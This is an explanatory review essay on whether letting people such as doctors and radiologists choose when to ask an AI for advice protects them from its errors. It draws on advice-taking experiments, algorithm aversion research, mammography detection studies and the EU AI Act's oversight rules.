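# Choosing when to consult an AI: does it protect people from the AI's errors?

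## Asking, accepting and checking: the background

Many artificial intelligence (AI) tools give advice only when somebody asks for it. Suppose a doctor with a chatbot open on the computer sees a patient who has an infection and weak kidneys. The doctor is fairly sure which antibiotic to prescribe but less sure of the dose. The doctor can spend half a minute typing the question to the chatbot, whose answer may be right or wrong, or decide without asking.

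Up to three decisions follow. The doctor first decides whether to ask the chatbot. After getting an answer, the doctor decides whether to accept all or part of it and, at some point before signing the prescription, whether to check it in the hospital's drug guide or with a pharmacist. The doctor can get any of these decisions wrong while getting the others right. For example, a doctor who never asks may confidently write a wrong dose that the chatbot could have corrected. A doctor who does ask may accept and prescribe a wrong dose from the chatbot, when a minute with the drug guide would have prevented the mistake.

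*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI help, defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. When people get advice only on request, underreliance also includes not asking for advice that would have corrected their answer.

Whether the freedom to ask protects people from an AI's errors depends on when they ask for advice, accept it and check it. People who ask for and accept advice on only some cases are relying on the AI selectively. Selective reliance succeeds when those are the cases where the advice improves their answers. The AI's mistakes on the other cases then don't affect them. But people may ask mostly about the things they understand least, where wrong answers are hardest to notice. Choosing well takes self-knowledge, which here means the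 ability to tell which of one's own answers are likely to be right.

The chatbot in the second window gives opt-in advice, which some papers call "on demand". The hospital could instead build the same AI model into its prescribing software and show a suggested dose for every patient, which would be always-shown advice. Or the software could show nothing until its own calculation flags a dose as too high for the patient's kidneys, which would be system-triggered advice. The model and its error rate could be identical in all three set-ups, but they differ in who picks the cases on which the doctor sees its output. With opt-in advice, the doctor picks them, and the cases on which the doctor asks are called the consulted cases.

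In all of these arrangements, the doctor reads the advice and then decides. Delegation means handing the case to the AI without seeing its answer, as a pharmacy would if it let software approve repeat prescriptions. In *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review of 120 articles, Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish advisory AI, which leaves the decision to a person, from AI that acts by itself. They also treat asking for advice and using it as separate events with separate causes. Experimenters have mostly studied how people use advice.

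### The judge-advisor experiment

Much of what psychologists know about advice comes from one laboratory procedure, the judge-advisor system, which Sniezek and Buckley described in 1995. A participant, the "judge", makes a numerical estimate: the distance between two cities, say, or the number of coins in a jar. The experimenter then shows the judge an estimate from somebody else, the "advisor". Finally the judge gives a second estimate, sometimes with a bonus for accuracy. The three numbers yield a measure of how far the advice moved the judge:

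weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A judge who starts at 100, sees advice of 160 and ends at 120 has moved 20 out of a possible 60, which gives a weight of 0.33. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. The formula fails when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero, so researchers usually drop those trials. A few judges overshoot the advice or move away from it, which produces values above 1 or below 0. Researchers usually reset these to 1 or 0. Such cases are rare, and made up under 3% of observations in the first study of *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* (Wang and Du, 2018).

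A judge has reason to move further than 0.33. Suppose the true value in the example is 140. The first estimate was then off by 40 and the advice by 20, but their midpoint, 130, is off by only 10, because the two errors lie on opposite sides of the truth and partly cancel. This doesn't happen on every trial, but it happens often enough that a judge with one advisor of about equal skill generally does best by averaging. Researchers therefore treat a weight of 0.5 as the benchmark.

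*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found in three studies that people gave advice less weight than their own opinion, a tendency known as egocentric discounting. It also found that advisors lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. By the time *Advice taking and decision-making* (Bonaccio and Dalal, 2006) reviewed the field, discounting was the standard result. Later papers quote the finding that people move roughly 30 to 35% of the way towards the advice.

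*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) is the largest check on that figure, pooling 129 independent datasets covering 17,296 people. Judges moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description of the advisor suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. That description was the only unique predictor of the overall weight. Age, gender and how individualistic the judge's culture was made no detectable difference. So "about a third" holds up when the judge knows little about the advisor, but a favourable description is enough to make people weigh the advice almost equally with their own estimate.

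Wang and Du point to earlier work in which judges often kept their original estimate, sometimes moved part of the way towards the advice and sometimes adopted it entirely. A mean weight of 0.33 could therefore come from a group in which hardly anyone moved by a third. For the doctor, who must write down one dose, accepting advice is probably closer to a yes-or-no choice than the formula suggests.

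One explanation for why people discount advice is that judges know their own reasons but cannot see the advisor's. This explanation is incomplete because, as Wang and Du note, discounting persists in unfamiliar tasks, where judges have hardly more evidence for their own view than for the advisor's. Wang and Du attribute discounting to both judges' confidence in their first answer and their trust in the advisor. They had students estimate the number of coins in photographs of a glass. When the advisor was unnamed, students gave the advice a mean weight of 0.24. In a second study, participants who saw blurred photographs felt less confident and gave the advice a weight of 0.45, against 0.36 for those who saw clear ones. In a third, participants gave a weight of 0.51 to an advisor introduced as a trained expert and 0.20 to one introduced as a novice. The expert's estimates were also better,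 so some of that difference may reflect the quality of the advice rather than the label.

Confidence also affects the earlier decision of whether to ask. Baines and colleagues conclude that overconfident people seek less advice from both humans and AI. Someone who is wrongly sure of an answer is therefore less likely both to ask for advice and to change their mind if they get it anyway.

Discounting advice may sometimes be sensible. The thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* acknowledges that participants in these experiments would earn more if they took more advice, but notes that outside the experiments they live among people who may mislead them, where too much trust can do great harm. A habit of discounting advice may therefore reduce their earnings a little in the laboratory while protecting them from much greater harm elsewhere. The strength of this argument for AI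 advice depends on how often the AI is wrong and how hard its errors are to see.

Weight on advice does not measure whether the advice was right. A weight of 1 shows good judgement if the chatbot gave the correct dose, but overreliance if it gave the wrong one. Some experimenters therefore use two measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, and Raees and Papangelis count ten such studies among their 22. The first measure is how often people whose first answer was wrong switched after receiving correct advice. The second is how often people whose first answer was right kept their answer after receiving wrong advice. Both exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, since that agreement may be coincidence.

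### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

So far, the advisor could be a person or a machine. Two much-cited papers are about what changes when it is a machine, and their titles suggest opposite answers.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tried to explain why people so often prefer a human forecaster to a statistical model that forecasts better. In the first of their five studies, 361 participants played business school admissions officers, whose task was to predict how well real past applicants had done, as a percentile of the class, from data such as test scores and work experience. Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true results, some saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model and the true results, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine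 their pay for ten further applicants, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. In two later studies, participants instead ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers.

Human forecasters consistently made more error than the model, by 15 to 29% on the applicants and 90 to 97% on the airline task. Dietvorst and colleagues chart people's choices, and two reanalyses of their public data give the counts behind the chart. *An example data analysis* covers the first study, and *Reproducing the original findings* covers the larger airline study of 1,036 people.

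| What participants saw before choosing | Chose the model, applicants | Chose the model, airline passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own forecasts and results | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's forecasts and results | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Seeing their own errors barely affected people's choices, but seeing the model's errors reduced the share who chose it by more than half in the applicant task and by about a quarter in the airline task. Yet across the five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both the model and the human perform (83%) saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even these people were significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. In the fourth, a smaller airline study,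 the difference was in the same direction but could have been chance. The effect also appeared when the alternative to the model was another participant, so it was not simply vanity about one's own forecasts. People seem to have lost confidence in the model more readily than in the human, since watching the model lowered confidence in it in all four studies, while watching the human lowered confidence in the human in only one.

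In the applicant task, these participants committed ten payments to one source before seeing any of the ten forecasts, so they could not use the model's number for one applicant and their own for the next. That is closer to delegating than to taking advice in the judge-advisor sense. The result is good evidence that people abandon a machine faster than they abandon a person after seeing an error, but weaker evidence about how much of the model's advice they would have taken case by case.

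Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used the judge-advisor procedure and kept the advice identical while changing its label. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw advice of 163 pounds (he weighed 164). Half were told that the advice came from an algorithm and half that it came from other participants. Both labels were accurate, because the "algorithm" was an average of earlier guesses. People gave the advice a weight of 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human one. The weights were 0.37 and 0.21 when people forecast songs' positions in the music charts, and 0.38 and 0.26 when they guessed whether one stranger would find another attractive, funny and good company. Logg and her colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of this last experiment, and on average they wrongly predicted that people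 would trust the advice more under the human label.

Further experiments tested the limits of the effect. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task and had 403 people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Another experiment compared 301 members of the public with 70 US national security professionals. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. The doctor with the chatbot may resemble the professionals more than the public. If so, accepting too little advice could be as dangerous as accepting too much.

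The two papers' findings are compatible because their participants chose under different conditions and made different comparisons. Participants in *Algorithm appreciation* had no record of the algorithm's performance. The control groups in *Algorithm Aversion* had none either, and they also preferred the model, by 65% to 35% in the applicant task. The aversion appeared after participants saw the model make errors. Logg and colleagues make the same point, and complain that other authors cite *Algorithm Aversion* as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, which that paper never claimed. The comparison also matters because people can prefer an algorithm to other people's judgement and still prefer their own judgement to both.

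In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 people that their advice came either from one randomly chosen participant or from an algorithm that drew on the estimates of 314 participants. The sensible weight to give the advice is about 0.5 for the single participant and close to 1 for the average of 314. People gave the participant's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. They gave the algorithm more weight than the person, but fell further short of the sensible weight for the algorithm.

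Later reviewers have moved away from asking which tendency is the true one. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) calls both attitudes context-dependent and warns that unreflective appreciation may turn into overreliance. Baines and colleagues, in the fullest of these reviews, find that past mistakes tend to count more heavily against AI advisors than against human ones, which is consistent with the 2015 studies. They also suggest that much of the disagreement between studies may come from how the experimenter introduces the advisor and how competent it sounds. Their review is narrative and reports no pooled effect, but this suggestion agrees with the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, in which the advisor's description moved people by 16 percentage points. The type of task also matters. In one study that Baines and colleagues describe, people preferred an AI advisor for arithmetic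 and a human one for reading the emotion in a face.

This suggests that a chatbot user can err in either direction. Before users see the chatbot make a mistake, its reputation for competence encourages them to accept its answers, including wrong ones. After seeing a mistake, they may stop using it even if it is still more accurate than they are. In much professional work, users never see the mistake. Logg and colleagues give the example of financial and geopolitical forecasts whose accuracy nobody can judge for years. A doctor who never hears how the patient fared is in a similar position.

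### Advice that arrives unasked

In nearly all of these experiments, participants receive advice whether or not they want it. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people decided first and then received the AI's advice. This design makes sense because experimenters need both a first answer and a piece of advice on every case to calculate who switched and who didn't. *Seeking advice* notes that most of the older research on human advisors has also examined how people use advice once they have it.

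In their model of advice taking, Bonaccio and Dalal proposed that the weight people give advice may depend partly on whether it is optional or imposed, and Bailey and colleagues recorded which it was in the studies they pooled. Logg and colleagues let participants choose between advice from an algorithm and advice from another participant, and 39 of 52 chose the algorithm, but they could not decline both. Studies have also mostly left out checking. The people who forecast song positions were told not to search the internet, which is the first thing many chatbot users would do if they doubted an answer.

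The advice also differs in form. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) notes that experimenters in this field typically fix the algorithm's behaviour in advance and present its advice as a number or a short recommendation. A chatbot gives reasons, often fluently, and answers follow-up questions, so a person can keep asking until satisfied.

The figure of one third is therefore a limited guide to opt-in advice, because it is an average over cases that an experimenter selected. People who select their own cases probably ask more often about hard ones, and the students who saw blurred photographs gave advice more weight than those who saw clear ones. There is also evidence that people use advice more when they have paid for it. The weight they give to advice they ask for could therefore be well above one third, whether the advice is right or wrong. The formula can't be applied to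 cases on which nobody asks, because a judge who never requests advice gives only a first estimate, with nothing to compare it with.

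## The case that choosing when to ask protects people

The view that choice protects people starts from the fact that a chatbot's wrong dose cannot reach the patient if the doctor never asks the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot would give a wrong dose for 10 of every 100 patients. If its suggestion appears for all 100, the doctor has to spot and reject 10 wrong doses. A doctor who asks about only 30 patients will see about three, provided the chatbot is wrong no more often about those 30 than about the rest.

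Even experts find it hard to reject a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (X-rays of the breast). For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experimenters invented both the AI and its error rate, so the figures don't measure how often real software misleads radiologists. Experience may protect people better on other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight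 MR angiography*, a study with only nine readers, false marks on brain scans strongly swayed the inexperienced readers but did not sway the very experienced ones.

Software can also mislead readers by marking nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which the AI failed to mark some cancers. In those cases, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%, and readers spent less time on the images. When advice is always shown, an unmarked image suggests that there is nothing to find. A reader who hasn't asked for advice has no reason to draw that conclusion.

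Supporters of choice also argue that unrequested advice can provoke reactance, in which people who feel that somebody is restricting their freedom push back to restore it. Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, asked 130 students to choose among four granola bars, described mainly by taste and calories. Each student then read a recommendation from either a health and fitness magazine or a shopper who had taken part in a taste test. When the magazine recommended one of the two best bars, 71% of students chose it, compared with 93% when the magazine recommended against it. The shopper's advice made no significant difference.

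In a second experiment, with 90 students, the magazine's warning backfired only when students thought their choice mattered. Among those who believed they might receive the bar they picked, 95% chose the one the magazine had advised against, compared with 44% of those who expected any free sample to be random. The groups were small and the stakes trivial, but the result is a problem for always showing advice, because people resisted advice that contradicted their first impression, which is when good advice could correct a mistake. Supporters of letting people choose when to ask infer that people would resist less if they had asked for the advice. Fitzsimons and Lehmann gave all the advice unasked in the first three of their four experiments, though, so those experiments can't confirm this.

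### Control over an imperfect algorithm

Choice may also make people more willing to use an algorithm. After watching a model make errors, many people abandon it even when it outperforms them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether giving people a little control would reduce this reluctance. In a university laboratory, 288 people used nine facts about each of 20 real high school students to predict the student's percentile on a mathematics test. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. Everyone learned that a statistical model was available and that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

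People in one group had to use either only the model's forecasts or only their own, and 32% chose the model. In another group, people who chose the model could adjust each of its forecasts by up to ten percentiles, and 76% chose it. In a third, they could overrule the model on 10 of the 20 students, and 73% chose it. The two groups with some control over the forecasts made smaller errors and earned more, because more of their members relied on the model.

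A second study, with 816 people online, varied how much they could adjust the model's forecasts. When they could make no adjustments, 47% chose the model. The share was 71% when they could adjust each forecast by up to five or ten percentiles, and 68% when the limit was two. In a third study, people who had been free to modify the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose an algorithm for later forecasts.

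These experiments are good evidence that control reduces underreliance. They are weaker evidence for opt-in advice, because participants chose how to use the model's forecasts, not whether to see them. The findings may even suggest that opting in is unnecessary. If letting people adjust a forecast by two percentiles works about as well as letting them adjust it by ten, then a doctor who sees a suggested dose for every patient and is free to change it may already have enough control to accept the advice.

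The first study also had a fourth group, whose members saw the model's forecast for each student before giving their own and could depart from it as far as they liked. Their forecasts differed from the model's by 8 percentiles on average, compared with 19 for people who didn't see the model's forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that the fourth group anchored on the model, meaning that their estimates were drawn towards the first number they saw. Anchoring helped them by preventing very large errors, but it would do harm when the advice was worse than the person's own judgement.

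For that reason, supporters of choice want people to look at the case before they see the AI's answer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a similar proposal that radiologists first read the images unaided and write down their impression. Opt-in advice allows an unaided look but does not guarantee one, since the doctor can ask the AI before thinking about the dose.

### Computer marks on mammograms

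In breast screening, radiologists read mammograms from mostly healthy women and decide whom to recall for more tests. From the late 1990s, they could use computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on the image. According to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, the use of CAD in US digital screening rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012. Radiologists normally read the images first, then switched on all the marks to check for anything they had overlooked. Standard practice strongly discouraged them from dropping a finding just because the software hadn't marked it.

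Many of the software's marks were false alarms. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including earlier mammograms of 31 women whose cancers were found after a negative screening. The software marked at least one spot in 73 of the 89 cases without cancer. With the marks, the radiologists identified 42% of the cancers, compared with 32% without them, but they also recalled 24% of the women without cancer instead of 17%.

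Radiologists also dismissed many correct marks. In *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, Samulski, Hupse and colleagues (2010) explained this by arguing that radiologists often miss a cancer because they notice the spot but judge it harmless. A mark that only draws attention to the spot gives these radiologists little reason to change their minds.

Their interactive system therefore hid every mark until the reader clicked on a suspicious place. If the software had found something there, its outline appeared in a colour between red and yellow that showed the software's estimate of how likely it was to be cancer. Marks elsewhere stayed hidden. The researchers expected readers to tolerate more false marks if most stayed hidden, so they set the software to make about two per normal image, when about 0.5 was common in practice.

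Four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists who could read mammograms tested the system on 120 cases, 40 of which contained a cancer that the original screening had missed. Everyone read every case once with the system and once without it. Samulski and colleagues measured the average share of cancers that readers located correctly while raising false alarms on no more than 10% of normal cases. They also calculated the results of using a formula to average each reader's suspicion score with the software's.

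| Readers | Without the software | Clicking to reveal marks | Scores averaged by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| Five non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| All nine | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

Eight of the nine readers did better with the interactive system, and the average reading time barely changed. The non-radiologists gained most. The radiologists gained less than they would have from the formula, which gave them no say in how to use the software's score. One radiologist did worse with the system than without it. With only four radiologists, these differences could easily be due to chance. Samulski and colleagues suggest that the radiologist who did worse had too little training in how much weight to give the software.

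Readers were also more likely to click on spots the software had marked correctly than on those it had marked falsely. The software had marked 41 spots correctly and 546 falsely, and readers clicked on an average of about 33 of the correct marks (81%) and 272 of the false ones (50%). Choosing when to ask therefore kept half of the false marks out of sight, along with about a fifth of the correct ones. This is roughly how supporters of selective reliance say it works, though readers still saw about eight false marks for every correct one.

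The 2010 study had no group that saw all the marks. *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013) included that comparison. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 cases twice, once with the interactive system and once with traditional marks. In the traditional readings, the researchers recorded findings before and after the marks appeared, so they could also score unaided reading. Readers scored 0.57 unaided and 0.62 with the interactive system on a measure of how well they located cancers at low false-alarm rates, a statistically significant gain. Traditional marks did not change the unaided score.

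This is encouraging for opt-in advice, but the two systems differed in more than who chose when to look. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*, the interactive system gave a suspicion score for each spot, while the traditional one showed outlines without scores. The interactive marks also appeared during the reading rather than after it. Better information or timing could therefore explain some or all of the gain. Outside radiology, Buçinca and colleagues, as well as researchers studying face matching, have also compared requested advice with advice shown every time.

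Mammography software has since improved, and always-shown marks now look more useful than they did in 2013. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes a 2025 study in which Gommers and colleagues had 12 radiologists read 150 examinations with and without AI support. Their accuracy rose from 0.93 to 0.97 with the AI, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Eye tracking showed that they looked directly at less of the breast with the AI (9.5%, down from 11.1%) and spent longer on the lesions. Looking at less of the breast did no measurable harm on these cases, but it could lead radiologists to miss a cancer that the AI hadn't marked.

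Gommers and colleagues did not let readers choose when to see the marks. In July 2025, the Radiological Society of North America reported that the team was running further studies to compare showing AI findings as soon as a case opens with showing them on request. *ESR Essentials*, which sets out recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cautiously supports AI in screening but says the best way to introduce it is unknown.

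Choice can be hard to study outside the laboratory. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists could decide whether to read each examination in an AI-supported viewer. Users told the researchers that some radiologists used that viewer for examinations the AI had tagged as normal and then switched to other software for the rest. One reason was that colleagues could compare annotations more easily when they all used the same viewer. The AI's tag was also visible in the worklist, so radiologists had already seen some of the AI's advice when they chose a viewer.

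### The right not to use a system

European lawmakers have made a similar freedom part of human oversight. The current text of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply "high-risk" AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing a system "to decide, in any particular situation, not to use" it. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on it. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

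Article 14 does not require software to hide its advice until somebody asks. A hospital system that suggests a dose for every patient could comply if the doctor could ignore the suggestion. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. It generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, rather than relying on one overseer's freedom to reject it.

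The article does not apply yet. Under a July 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the later date covers medical devices, and that the two dates were postponed from August 2026 and August 2027. Systems already on the market by then will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

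### When people fail to ask

The main objection to relying on choice is that people don't always realise when they need advice. A doctor who is wrongly sure of a dose has no reason to consult the chatbot, and a radiologist can't click on a cancer they haven't noticed. Samulski and colleagues accept that their interactive system does nothing about such oversights. In their study, readers on average neither clicked on nor reported 5 of the 41 spots the system had correctly marked. The average for the four radiologists was 6.5. They had clicked on fewer marks than the non-radiologists, which the researchers thought might reflect greater confidence.

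Samulski and colleagues reply that such oversights are uncommon (5 of 41 spots, or 12%) and that mistakes of interpretation matter more. Supporters can add that readers may not act on a mark shown unasked, as the unchanged score in 2013 suggests. To catch the spots that readers still miss, Samulski and colleagues propose that the software could display the most suspicious unclicked marks once the reader has finished.

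The 12% may be too low for ordinary screening. The readers knew roughly how many cases contained cancer, and the researchers told them to mark at least one finding per case unless the case was obviously normal. Both would encourage readers to search and click more than in a real clinic, where cancer is rare. Gommers and colleagues also found gains with newer software, which weakens the argument that unrequested marks achieve little. The backstop would probably help, but the system would trigger that advice, so by proposing it Samulski and colleagues concede that the reader's choice is not enough by itself.

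How much choosing when to ask protects people depends on what the AI's advice would have changed. Suppose a doctor decides not to ask a chatbot about 100 prescriptions, 4 of which are wrong. If the chatbot would have corrected 3 of those but talked the doctor out of 5 correct prescriptions, then not asking prevented two errors overall. If it would have talked the doctor out of only 1 correct prescription, then not asking led to two more errors than asking would have. The second outcome is more likely with a more accurate chatbot, unless the doctor is nearly always right about the patients they don't ask about.

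## The case that people ask where they are least able to catch a mistake

A doctor who asks a chatbot about fewer patients will see proportionately fewer wrong doses only if the chatbot is wrong no more often about those patients than about the rest. People who think that choosing when to ask concentrates the risk doubt that this is so. They argue that doctors usually ask when they are unsure, and that they are unsure mostly about difficult patients, such as one with failing kidneys who needs an antibiotic that interacts with two other drugs the patient takes. The chatbot may also make more mistakes about these patients. If so, its error rate for them is higher than the rate its maker advertises, which is an average over all kinds of patients.

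A doctor who already knows the dose can see that the chatbot's dose is different, but one who couldn't work it out has little to compare it with and may notice only a glaring mistake. By this argument, a doctor who chooses when to ask would avoid wrong answers that they would mostly have caught anyway, and would still receive the ones they can't catch.

A short formula combines these steps:

accepted AI errors = P(ask) × P(AI wrong, given asked) × P(accept, given wrong and asked)

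The result is the share of all cases in which a person asks, gets a wrong answer and accepts it. When advice is always shown, P(ask) is in effect 1. Opt-in advice lowers P(ask), but if people ask mostly about hard cases, the answers they get are more likely to be wrong and they are more likely to accept the wrong ones, which can cancel much of the benefit.

### A worked example

Suppose that 80 of a doctor's next 100 prescriptions are easy and 20 are hard. All the figures in this example are invented.

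| | 80 easy cases | 20 hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor is right without advice | 95% | 50% |
| Chatbot is right | 98% | 80% |
| Doctor accepts the advice when it is wrong | 30% | 90% |
| Doctor still makes a mistake when the advice is right | 1% | 5% |

Suppose also that the doctor writes the right dose whenever they reject a wrong one. Without the chatbot, the doctor makes 14 mistakes, 4 on the easy cases and 10 on the hard ones.

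The chatbot is wrong on 1.6 of the easy cases and 4 of the hard ones, an overall error rate of 5.6%. If its advice always appears, the doctor accepts 0.48 wrong answers on easy cases and 3.6 on hard ones, or 4.08 in all. The doctor also makes about 1.6 mistakes despite correct advice, which brings the total to 5.7.

If the doctor asks only on the 20 hard cases, the chatbot's error rate on the consulted cases is 20%, more than three times its overall rate. The formula gives 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.036, or 3.6 accepted AI errors per 100 cases. The doctor avoids the chatbot on 80% of cases but accepts only 12% fewer of its errors. Total errors rise from 5.7 to 8.4, because the doctor makes all 4 of their own mistakes on the easy cases, most of which the chatbot would have prevented.

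| | Wrong AI answers seen | Accepted AI errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Advice always shown | 5.6 | 4.08 | 5.7 |
| Doctor asks on the 20 hard cases | 4 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| Doctor asks on 20 cases at random | 1.1 | 0.8 | 12.3 |

Reducing the errors a chatbot causes is therefore not the same as reducing total errors. A doctor who never asks the chatbot accepts none of its mistakes but, in this example, makes the most errors overall. Asking about random cases leads the doctor to accept far fewer AI errors than asking about the hard ones, but it leaves them without help on most of the cases where they needed it. The chatbot's errors are concentrated in the hard cases partly because the doctor uses it where it is most useful. The doctor makes 4.4 mistakes on the hard cases with the chatbot and 10 without it, even though they accept 90% of its wrong answers. Asking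 about hard cases would do more harm than good only if the chatbot were right on fewer than about 47% of them.

Which arrangement is better depends on the easy cases. The doctor sees advice on the hard cases either way, so the 90% acceptance rate doesn't affect the gap between 5.7 mistakes when advice always appears and 8.4 when it is opt-in, unless people treat advice differently when they have asked for it. If the chatbot were right on only 80% of the easy cases, the doctor would make 9.8 mistakes when advice always appears, and opt-in advice, still at 8.4, would be better. The two arrangements lead to the same number of mistakes when the chatbot is right on about 86% of easy cases. That is well below the doctor's own 95%, because the doctor rejects most wrong advice on easy cases and benefits from nearly all the correct advice.

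A small study of brain scans shows how the two goals can conflict. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the three least experienced readers looked at places that the software had falsely marked as aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. They were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without the software but in only 7 with it, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of 9. But they also found all of the real aneurysms with the software, compared with 69% without it. A hospital that counted only the errors the software caused would conclude that these readers should not use it, while one that worried most about missed aneurysms would want them to.

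### Harder tasks, more weight on advice

The example assumes that people accept advice more readily on hard cases. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with about 1,500 people. Participants guessed how many people were in each of ten photographs of crowds, saw advice and guessed again. The hardest photograph showed 5,000 people and the easiest showed 15. Each easy photograph was an enlarged corner of a hard one, so the two kinds differed mainly in crowd size.

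In the first experiment, the advice was always the true number. On the hard photographs, participants were less confident in their first guesses and gave the advice 0.15 more weight. The difference shrank to 0.08 when the researchers controlled for other influences, including how confident and accurate the first guess was. Half the participants read that the advice came from an algorithm, and half read that it was the average guess of 5,000 people. The algorithm label raised the weight by 0.11, and by a further 0.04 on hard photographs. The extra increase on hard photographs was almost the same size in all three experiments. In the second experiment, participants gave the algorithm more weight than the crowd only on the hard photographs.

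It is sensible to rely more on advice when a task is hard if the advice is good, and here it was perfect. The third experiment is more relevant to the AI's mistakes, because half of the advice was double the true number. People gave this bad advice about 0.11 less weight than the good advice, so they could partly tell the two apart. The size of this gap depended on how hard the photograph was. Judging by how the researchers coded their variables, the gap narrowed on hard photographs, which is consistent with the selection argument. Bogert and colleagues conclude only that people respond to both the difficulty of the task and the quality of the advice.

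Earlier findings conflict on how difficulty affects people's use of algorithms. Bogert and colleagues acknowledge that Logg and colleagues found no effect of difficulty on people's preference for algorithms, and that another team found people relied on algorithms less as tasks became harder. But these results concern only algorithms. For advice in general, students gave more weight to advice when the photographs of coins were blurred, which matches the pattern among the people who counted crowds.

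In all these experiments, people saw the advice whether or not they wanted it. Gino and Moore's much-cited *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* (a 2006 working paper, published in a journal in 2007) seems to address cases where people choose whether to see advice. It reported two studies in which people gave advice too much weight on difficult tasks and too little on easy ones, and it reported the same pattern when people had to seek the advice out.

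That result is no longer reliable. Moore wrote in November 2024 that he believes Gino collected, entered and analysed the data. His statement is on the *Effects Of Task Difficulty On Use Of Advice* page of Many Co-Authors, where co-authors record the origin of a paper's data. Moore never had the raw data, reports that a replication failed to confirm the results, and is unsure whether the paper's claims are true. The link between difficulty and the weight people give advice still has independent support from Bogert and colleagues, but the claim that it also holds for advice people ask for has lost its main support.

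Raees and Papangelis likewise conclude from their review that people who lack expertise tend to rely too heavily on AI, even more so as tasks become more complex. They add that researchers who measure reliance on AI often leave out task difficulty.

### Noticing a wrong answer

The closest real counterpart to the example's 30% and 90% comes from a study of ear infections, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025). It tested 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students on 21 photographs of children's eardrums. Participants had 30 seconds per photograph to choose between a normal eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum and an acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with diagnoses that appeared to come from an AI. The researchers had invented these diagnoses and made 3 of the 21 wrong.

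With the supposed AI, overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, but on the three photographs with wrong advice, accuracy fell from 41% to 25%. Participants had been right on their own in 322 of their 777 readings of these photographs, and in 174 of those (54%) they changed to a wrong diagnosis. They had been wrong on their own in the other 455 readings, and in 411 (90%) they were wrong again.

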